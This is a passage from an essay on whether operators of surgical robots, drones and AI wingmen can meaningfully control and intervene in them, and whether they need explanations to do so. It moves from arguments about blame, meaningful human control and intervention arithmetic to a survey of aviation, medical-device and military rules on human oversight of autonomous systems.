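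This is the most convincing version of the premise, but it undermines the claim that answering for harm requires control. Kiener's driver had no control over the accident but still owes an answer. If "answerable" means owing an explanation, someone can be answerable without control, but if it means deserving blame, there may be harms for which nobody is answerable. The argument works better as a conditional claim that a hospital or an air force has to give the operator control if it is going to blame the operator when things go wrong.

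### Fair blame takes control

Institutions tend to blame the operator. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who had little control takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. They made serious errors, but the automation had helped create the conditions for them.

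The 2018 Uber crash is a more recent but imperfect example. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the car's safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been looking at a phone, so some of the blame was fair. But American crash investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is in control.

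A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes how a military commander could end up in the same position. An ally's AI recommends a strike with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise it, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. Under Australian law the commander is answerable for the decision, even though they neither built nor reviewed the model and cannot fully audit it. In the story the strike goes well, which the article attributes to luck.

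This commander is a human in the loop, but may still lack what campaigners and diplomats call "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted a theory of free will in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they accept as their own. For machines, this gives two conditions, tracking and tracing.

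A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The researchers give the example of a network that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow in the background. It gave good results but was tracking the wrong thing, and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A surgical policy that recognised the cystic duct by the way light usually falls on it would also fail the condition, even if it had never made a mistake.

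The tracing condition requires at least one person among those who design or use the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a weapon could fail this condition even if nobody acts in bad faith. The programmers know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In surgery, the developers might know that a policy struggles with scar tissue, while the surgeon, who will have to face the patient, does not. Telling the surgeon about this weakness would do more for fairness than adding another stop button.

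*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that someone without control could accept responsibility in advance, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. This could make it fair to demand a general's resignation, but it is a less convincing basis for guilt, because agreeing to take the blame does not make someone a wrongdoer, and a junior drone operator gets little prestige in return.

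Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for what a weapon does. It can probably identify who has to answer. But if nobody in the chain understands the weapon, a clear chain of command only makes it easier to blame someone unfairly.

### Control takes the power to intervene

A person can control a robot without intervening while it acts. An artillery officer cannot call back a shell, but is still responsible for firing it. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks commanders can keep control of an autonomous weapon by following NATO's targeting procedures before they launch it. Peter Asaro, a critic of such weapons, insists that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

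Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require being close in time or space, though they doubt that current procedures give commanders enough understanding. They also count designing the surroundings as a form of control. A driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if planners gave it a separate lane. Restricting a surgical robot to patients with ordinary anatomy would be a similar measure.

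The premise is therefore false as a general claim about control, but a narrower version holds, because people can exercise control beforehand only over situations they foresee. A surgeon who authorises a robot on the basis of a scan has not decided what it should do about an artery that the scan missed. If rare failures remain after testing, someone watching the operation may have information that nobody had when approving it, and being able to intervene lets them use it.

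They may also use it badly. Suppose that a robot left to itself would cause 10 serious harms in 10,000 operations. A supervising surgeon stops 6 of them, but also takes over needlessly 50 times. If q is the probability that a needless takeover causes a serious harm, the number of harms that supervision prevents is

6 − 50q

The supervisor makes patients safer only if q, the share of needless takeovers that cause harm, is below 6/50, or 12%.

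Takeovers are probably not dangerous enough to cancel the benefit of supervision. Suppose surgeons operating alone cause serious harm in 1% of operations, and taking over halfway doubles this to 2%. The 50 needless takeovers would then cause one harm, and supervision would still reduce the total from 10 to 5. The benefit would disappear only if taking over were 12 times as risky as an ordinary operation.

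The result depends heavily on how often the surgeon interrupts. In the tissue experiment by Thompson and colleagues, the position alarm detected 19 of 21 failures but also went off in 21% of the trials that would have succeeded. At those rates, 10,000 operations would produce 9 useful takeovers and 2,100 needless ones. If each takeover carried a 2% risk of harm, a surgeon who took over at every alarm would cause about 42 harms while preventing 9.

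Explanations could improve or worsen these numbers. The figures below are invented, but the last row shows the kind of over-reliance that several experiments found.

| Supervision | Harms stopped | Needless takeovers | Break-even q | Net harms prevented if q is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 6 | 50 | 12% | 5 |
| Explanations that expose mistakes | 8 | 30 | 27% | 7.4 |
| Explanations that mostly persuade | 4 | 20 | 20% | 3.6 |

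The break-even point shows whether supervision is worth having, but a hospital choosing between two forms of supervision would have to compare their net harms. Persuasive explanations, for example, raise the break-even point because the surgeon interrupts less often, yet patients do worse than with no explanations.

The calculation treats every harm as equally serious and every intervention as a full takeover. A ten-second pause to look at the tissue would usually risk much less than a takeover. Hospitals could also give surgeons the power to intervene but limit when they use it, as aviation does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that pilots normally defer to an aircraft's collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency but can override it.

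### Intervening well takes timely understanding

Explanations are supposed to help a surgeon tell whether a robot's movement is wrong or merely unusual. Several writers on medical AI doubt that explanations are necessary and think hospitals should demand proof of reliability instead.

Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that medicine has always relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it works, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, verifying that a method gives accurate results can be more important than explaining how it does so.

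*Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. It argues that doctors can be justified in trusting an opaque algorithm if there is good evidence that it is reliable, such as validation tests and a record of successful use.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) warn against relying on explanations of AI decisions about individual patients. They argue that current methods can give a general idea of how a system works but are too unreliable to justify a particular decision. They recommend thorough validation as a more direct way to protect patients.

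These are strong arguments about whether a hospital should adopt a system, but its operator has to decide whether to intervene in a particular operation. A surgeon who knows that the robot succeeds in 99.9% of operations knows that it is probably right in this one, but the average doesn't help the surgeon identify the ten in 10,000 where it is about to do harm. London's drug example is helpful here too. Doctors who could not explain how aspirin worked still watched for bleeding, because experience had taught them that it was a sign of trouble. A robot's operator may likewise need to know its warning signs more than its inner workings.

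Durán and Jongsma themselves deny that reliability is enough to justify acting on an algorithm's output. Doctors still have to consider what is desirable for the patient. For example, a robot could correctly identify diseased tissue that the patient would rather keep than risk losing the use of a nerve.

Ghassemi and colleagues' criticism applies most clearly to methods that explain a finished network from outside. It applies less to Rudin's alternative of building interpretable models, or to a robot that displays a label such as "cystic duct" before clipping and whose movements depend on that label. Where such designs are unavailable, the warning seems right, and an operator would be better off with a well-tested robot, a list of warning signs and a stop button than with an explanation that may be false.

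To intervene, a person needs to know what the robot has recognised and what it is about to do, and sometimes why. This information and proof of the robot's reliability cannot replace each other.

### A safer robot that nobody can stop

Suppose a robot is ten times safer than any surgeon, but nobody can stop it once it starts and it cannot explain what it does. Using the same figures as before, surgeons operating alone would cause 100 serious harms in 10,000 operations and the robot would cause 10. Refusing to use the robot because nobody can intervene would lead to 90 more serious harms.

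If engineers could add a stop button, and surgeons used it as well as in the earlier example, the total would fall from 10 to 5, and leaving the button out would be hard to defend. Outcomes are therefore a reason to let a person intervene wherever that works, but not a reason to reject a much safer robot that lacks a stop button. In practice, the choice would rarely be this stark, because engineers could confirm that the robot was so safe only by trying it on thousands of patients, and a surgeon would have to be able to stop it during those trials.

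An average can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. Simpson and Müller discuss an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11 but makes the risk five times higher for a million people. Many would object to the second policy even though it saves more lives, because it sacrifices some people's safety for the sake of others. A robot that was ten times safer on average could similarly put patients with unusual anatomy at higher risk, since its training data would probably contain few people like them, so those patients should have a surgeon.

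Some reasons for keeping a person in control do not depend on counting harms. In surgery, the main one is the patient's consent. Patients can consent to an operation without understanding how the robot works, just as they consent to drugs that nobody fully understands. But they need to know how often the robot fails and that nobody will be able to stop it, and they need a real alternative. An informed patient who chooses the robot over that alternative is exercising the right that consent protects, so it would be odd to ban the robot in the name of consent.

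Consent given beforehand has limits, though. If a surgeon removing a gallbladder finds an unexpected tumour, they can stop and consider what the patient would want. A robot that nobody could stop would carry on with the original plan. A patient could also consent to this, but only if someone had told them about it.

In war, the corresponding claim is that a person should always make the decision to kill. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the Holy See among those who think it wrong in principle to let a machine control life and death, however advanced it is. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that moral reasoning cannot be reduced to rules and that machines cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both their argument and Sparrow's, and contends that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

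Suppose an autonomous weapon killed a tenth as many civilians as human soldiers would. Simpson and Müller argue that civilians on the other side would have good reason to accept it, because each of them would be safer. The weapon must still put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, they add, and its makers must reduce that risk as far as is technically feasible. In reply to Sparrow's point about respect, Königs argues that saving a life matters much more than sending a respectful message. He adds that the best way to respect civilians is arguably to do everything possible to avoid killing them.

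This is a powerful reply on behalf of civilians, but it does less to answer the view that anyone about to be killed, including an enemy soldier, is owed another person's judgement that their death is necessary. Casualty figures cannot refute that view, though people who hold it have to accept that more civilians would die if the safer weapon existed and was not used. It is also doubtful whether tests could establish that a weapon was ten times safer, since an enemy would look for situations in which it failed.

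### Oversight as an excuse for a bad system

The argument so far assumes that supervision is added to a robot that is already good enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) worries that supervision may become a substitute for making the system good enough. Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, for example to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The evidence suggested that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable and by letting agencies and suppliers shift the blame for errors to frontline staff, as in Elish's crumple zone.

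The same could easily happen with robots, particularly where the law requires oversight without requiring evidence that it works. A manufacturer whose robot failed too often to work alone could promise that a surgeon would be watching, which would make the robot look safe even if surgeons caught few of its failures.

Green proposes moving the burden from the individual supervisor to the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and give empirical evidence that any human oversight it plans will be effective. The public would then have a chance to review this justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval.

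The requirement for evidence would suit surgical robots well. In the study by Morais and colleagues, surgeons accepted most of the wrong overlays, and a result like this should count against a plan to rely on the surgeon. Public review is harder to apply to wingmen, because an air force that published their weaknesses would also reveal them to its enemies. Legislators or independent inspectors with access to secret test results might have to take the public's place.

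One can accept Green's criticism and still support supervision. A surgeon who stops only 6 out of 10 harms is still worth having if needless takeovers are safe enough. When regulators assess a robot's safety, they could count supervision as preventing only the share of failures that supervisors caught in realistic trials. Green's evidence also comes from officials who see little besides a score, whereas a surgeon can look at the tissue and may do better.

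### Patients, bystanders and enemies

Surgery is the easiest of the three settings to justify morally. The patient bears most of the risk, receives the benefit and can usually agree to both. Nobody in the operating theatre gains if the robot pauses, so the surgeon can insist on checking before an irreversible step, which normally takes little time. Emergencies are harder, because an unconscious patient cannot consent and a delay may be dangerous.

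A drone can injure people who never agreed to its flight and may not benefit from it. Simpson and Müller imagine a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only the Toads own cars and the other animals always walk. Someone walking under a delivery drone is in much the same position as those animals. Because the operator cannot ask everyone below for consent, the operator has a duty to protect them instead. Intervention is often easy, since a multi-rotor drone can hover or land. The drone also needs a safe automatic response for when the radio link fails, because the safety of the people below should not depend on a connection they know nothing about.

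A search drone is a more difficult case because the people below may include the missing person, who would probably accept some risk from it. If the operator keeps stopping the drone to protect bystanders in an almost empty forest, the missing person may die. The number of people below and the urgency of the search should affect how readily the operator interrupts.

With an AI wingman, delay helps the enemy. A pause that would be harmless in surgery could kill the pilot or the people the pilot is defending. Sparrow predicted that this would pressure armed forces to remove human oversight, especially in air combat, where a person may have too little time to decide. The enemy can also attack the radio link. Sparrow argues that once one country has weapons that work without supervision, others will have a strong incentive to follow.

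Another reason to let the pilot intervene is that an enemy can deliberately repeat a failure that would otherwise happen rarely and by chance. An opponent who discovers that an AI wingman mistakes a certain decoy for a fighter can use that decoy every time. A pilot who notices the pattern can change the plan faster than engineers can retrain the network.

The best response is probably to treat the wingman's different kinds of decision separately. It has to avoid a collision or an incoming missile on its own, because nobody could approve the manoeuvre in time. Even Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, accepts that it may be legitimate to relax the review rules for some systems that defend against time-critical attacks by hitting objects. Choosing to attack a crewed aircraft is different because the pilot may have tens of seconds to decide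 when the target is beyond visual range, and the people in that aircraft cannot consent to the risk of a mistake.

Keeping that decision with the pilot does not fully solve Sparrow's problem. Sparrow describes cockpit software that combines data from many sensors and shows other aircraft as icons marked friend or foe. If the software labels a friendly aircraft as hostile, the pilot may make the final decision and still kill the wrong people. Before the pilot is asked to approve an attack, the display should therefore show what the label is based on, such as a radar signal or a failure to answer an identification request.

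## What laws, regulators and armed forces require

US policy on autonomous weapons requires that operators can exercise judgement over the use of force, but it does not oblige the Air Force to show a pilot the basis for a target label. Official texts usually require a person to have some control over the machine, less often require an explanation, and hardly ever specify when the explanation must arrive. They differ in legal force, from EU law to drafts that governments may never adopt.

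### Civil aviation

EASA's 2024 concept paper (Issue 02) contains the most detailed requirements for explanation. Developers can use it to prepare for certification until binding rules exist. The paper sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority they have.

| Level | What the AI does | Explanation during operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves information the operator already gets | Nothing beyond existing design rules |
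| 1B | Helps the operator decide, for example by suggesting a diversion | Needed to use the suggestion |
| 2A and 2B | Decides and acts in a team with the operator | Needed for the two to work together |
| 3A | Works independently, though a person can override it | Needed for overriding |
| 3B | Works with no operator | None |

EASA's example of level 3A is one person on the ground managing several drones. Such operators have little attention to spare for each drone, but Issue 02 gives full guidance only for levels 1 and 2.

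EASA expects a developer to work out what explanation each output that matters to the operator's task needs. The developer also chooses the level of detail. Where a display is adjustable, operators should be able to set the level themselves. Software could also adjust it automatically within limits the designers set, for instance by cutting a message to three words when a drone is near an obstacle.

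The developer has to define when explanations will be available, considering the urgency of the situation and the operator's needs, but EASA sets no limit in seconds. It advises giving long-term, strategic information while the system is acting and short-term, tactical information beforehand. It also sees no benefit in explaining time-critical actions in real time. A drone's sudden swerve is both tactical and time-critical, so the first recommendation favours explaining it beforehand and the second afterwards. Training operators to know when the drone will swerve could probably satisfy both.

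Operators should also be able to request an explanation or more detail, though this helps only those who already suspect a mistake. Another objective is that operators should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action, whether or not they ask for it. This is the closest these texts come to requiring that operators understand a problem in time, but it works only if a runtime monitor detects the unsafe conditions.

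For now, EASA expects to keep machine learning out of the most safety-critical aviation components, which is stricter than any requirement for an explanation. Aviation engineers assign each component an assurance level from A (failure would be catastrophic) to E (failure would not affect safety), and EASA's exclusion covers levels A and B. It plans to reconsider as experience grows. EU aviation law does not cover aircraft on military, police or search-and-rescue missions for a state, although governments can choose to apply parts of it to some of them. The search drones common in the research may therefore fall under national rules instead.

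EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA (2026) listed its recent work in a September presentation to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, and NPA 2025-07 was the only formal rule proposal on AI in that list. In the same presentation, EASA warned that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough and suggested that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

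EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to level 3 and to reinforcement learning. The proposal covers operations in which the operator is remote or absent. Where there is no operator to override the system, its safety has to depend on testing and automatic safeguards, and explanations are useful only to engineers, certifiers and investigators.

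### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Articles 13 and 14 cover "high-risk" systems, which would normally include a surgical robot's policy because EU law already requires an outside body to assess the robot before anyone can sell it.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Most of the article concerns the instructions for use, which must cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. If a robot has no such ability, its manufacturer apparently has nothing to describe. The article therefore requires output that people can interpret, but not a reason for each action.

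Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

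A surgical robot needs more than an off switch to meet the "safe state" requirement, because an abrupt stop can itself do harm. The duty on automation bias is weaker, since it requires only awareness. Physicians with 20 hours of training on AI still followed wrong advice, so awareness alone may achieve little.

Article 14 sets no deadline for the information that overseers need. A regulator might accept the argument that nobody can oversee a fast robot "effectively" with late information, but the text does not settle the question. The Act's explicit right to an explanation, in Article 86, belongs to people affected by decisions in listed areas such as employment and credit, who can use it only after the decision.

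The EU AI Act applies to aircraft indirectly. EASA explains that Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, and that NPA 2025-07 is the agency's response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it will not govern a European AI wingman.

No surgical robot has to comply with these duties yet. As adopted, the Act would apply them to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest, and in December it proposed giving medical devices the same indirect treatment as aircraft.

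### FDA guidance on surgical devices

The US FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe a device's inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations in its labelling. Such guidance is not binding. Before an operation, a surgeon could learn from the labelling how often a robot fails, but this would not help the surgeon recognise a failure as it happens.

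In June 2024 the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts issued transparency principles that come a little closer to real-time explanation. The regulators suggest giving users information at the point in their work when they need it, for example on the screen. But neither document requires a surgical robot to explain itself during an operation. The FDA could still require an explanatory display for a particular robot if trials showed that surgeons could not use it safely without one.

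American law rewards explanation in one case. Software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so it would not cover a robot control policy that relies on endoscope images, even if the policy could explain its decisions.

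### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main American military text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Explainability was among the ideas new to the 2023 version, as *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* points out. The directive requires technology that is "explainable by relevant personnel". The word "by" is important here. Somebody, perhaps an engineer or an auditor, has to be able to explain the technology, but the weapon need not explain its actions to the operator. The directive's requirements for the operator's display are more modest:

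- trained operators can readily understand it, including which actions are theirs and which are the system's
- it gives transparent feedback on the system's status
- it provides clear procedures for switching functions on and off

The directive does not require that a person can override every attack. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. Some of these weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning an operator can end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, but the definition also covers weapons without this feature. More generally, the department's AI principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

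In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official cited the directive for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may be true of how American forces have used their weapons so far, but the directive does not require it.

An armed wingman would count as semi-autonomous if its pilot selected each target or a specific group of targets. The directive's examples of a specific group include a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. A pilot could therefore select four approaching fighters and leave the wingman to choose which to attack first and when to fire. If the wingman had no autonomous mode, it would not need the directive's senior review, in which three high officials approve a weapon before formal development and three approve it before it enters service.

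Operator-supervised weapons that defend an uncrewed vehicle against objects such as missiles are also exempt from this review. But if a wingman has one second to shoot down a missile, no operator could step in, so it would be hard to call the weapon operator-supervised.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover a wingman that carries only cameras and radar, even if the same software flies an armed one. This makes sense for a policy meant to prevent attacks on the wrong target, but an unarmed wingman can still collide with the fighter beside it, and flight-safety rules have to cover that risk.

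A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms can require a new senior review, and later software changes need tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. These provisions partly address Koopman's objection that an update can invalidate earlier test results, but someone still has to judge which changes are substantial.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by early September. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but it does not mention explanation.

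A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill, approved in June, would put more detailed rules into law. It would require supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or end an attack, manual control as a fail-safe, and adequate monitoring data, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. These records would mainly help investigators, because a pilot could not read them during an attack. The draft also provides for a central store of data on failures and near misses, which could help engineers find rare failures. But it relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

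### Complaints that the wording is too vague or too strict

Nobody has formally defined "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The United States told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. Just Security gives an example of the trouble this can cause, in which a drone swarm is sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before it arrives. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may then attack them one by one, or who would be responsible if it hit something else. A pilot directing an AI wingman would face the same problem, with less time to decide, if a flight of enemy fighters split up.

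Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive binds only the Department of Defense and not, for example, the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones. The organisation also wants the senior reviews to be open and waivers to be limited. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI may select targets faster than people can check them.

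According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders treated the review process in the directive's earlier version as a barrier to building autonomous systems at all. In its memorandum, the White House criticizes previous administrations more broadly for slowing the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy".

The American defence of flexible wording has some merit, since a pilot can exercise more judgement over a target four minutes away than over one four seconds away. But the word "appropriate" is too vague to guide an engineer designing a display. The Pentagon could keep the flexible wording and still require each programme to write down which decisions its operators will make, how long they will have and what they will see.

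### Allies, the UN and China

American allies use similarly flexible phrases. The Cove lists "appropriate human oversight" for the British armed forces and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO. British defence principles from 2022 also require that relevant individuals appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers include ways to achieve this. NATO's principles include explainability, meaning that AI should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. Neither set of principles specifies whether people must have this understanding before, during or after an attack.

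At the UN, states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A draft that their expert group considered in 2026 would, on paper, have gone further than the American directive. According to a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), one paragraph required human judgement and control, and another required the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Campaigners had pressed for something similar. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' "functional understanding" of a weapon a key part of meaningful human control. This standard is practical because a pilot can know how a wingman behaves without knowing how its network computes.

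Some governments thought such language could demand too much. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey accepts autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within a mission that a person has authorised. It rejects reading "control" as constant direct control of a weapon in every phase. Turkey's position seems right for collision avoidance, where nobody could react in time, but less convincing for the choice of whom to attack.

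In September the expert group adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes as heavily watered down. The convention's review conference followed in November. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Løvold recounts how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol was weakened over the last two days of the conference until, at about 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" became "elaborate" and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were removed.

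The expert group has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Campaigners counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

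Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed the subject when they met in Shenzhen that month. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, Voice of America reported in November 2026 in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...". Even if both sides honour it, "involved" requires little, because a commander who approved a mission in the morning would arguably be involved in everything the aircraft did that afternoon.

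### Control without explanation

| Text | Is an explanation required? | When? | Can a person override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 (guidance) | Yes, for levels 1B to 3A | The developer decides; not in real time if time-critical | Oversight at level 2, override at 3A, no operator at 3B |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (law, not yet in application for surgical robots) | Output must be interpretable | No deadline | Yes, including a safe stop |
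| FDA guidance and principles (not binding) | General information about the device | Mainly before use | No general rule |
| US Directive 3000.09 (military policy) | "Relevant personnel" must be able to explain the technology | No deadline | Deactivation, but not a veto over every attack |
| US Senate committee draft | Records of targeting logic | None reported | Yes |
| UK defence principles | Relevant people must understand outputs | No deadline | Human involvement that suits the context |
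| NATO principles | Systems must be understandable | No deadline | Disengagement or deactivation |
| Planned UN instrument | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| US–China understanding, as Bessent described it | No | No | Human involvement only |

The White House memorandum and the US–China understanding call for human control or involvement but don't mention explanation. The Senate draft and the directive go further by giving operators monitoring data or status, but not reasons.

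An operator can sometimes intervene well knowing only what the robot is about to do, so leaving out reasons is not always a mistake. For fast decisions, requiring the robot to display its next action could do more good than requiring a full explanation. Most of these texts do not clearly require even such a display.

They also contain little about whether supervision works. The American directive is better on this point than its vague wording suggests. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, the reviewing officials must verify that its interface and training have been shown to let operators exercise appropriate judgement. Flight tests with deliberately inserted faults would be one way to show this. But the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases, and a wingman whose pilot selects all the targets could enter service without it.
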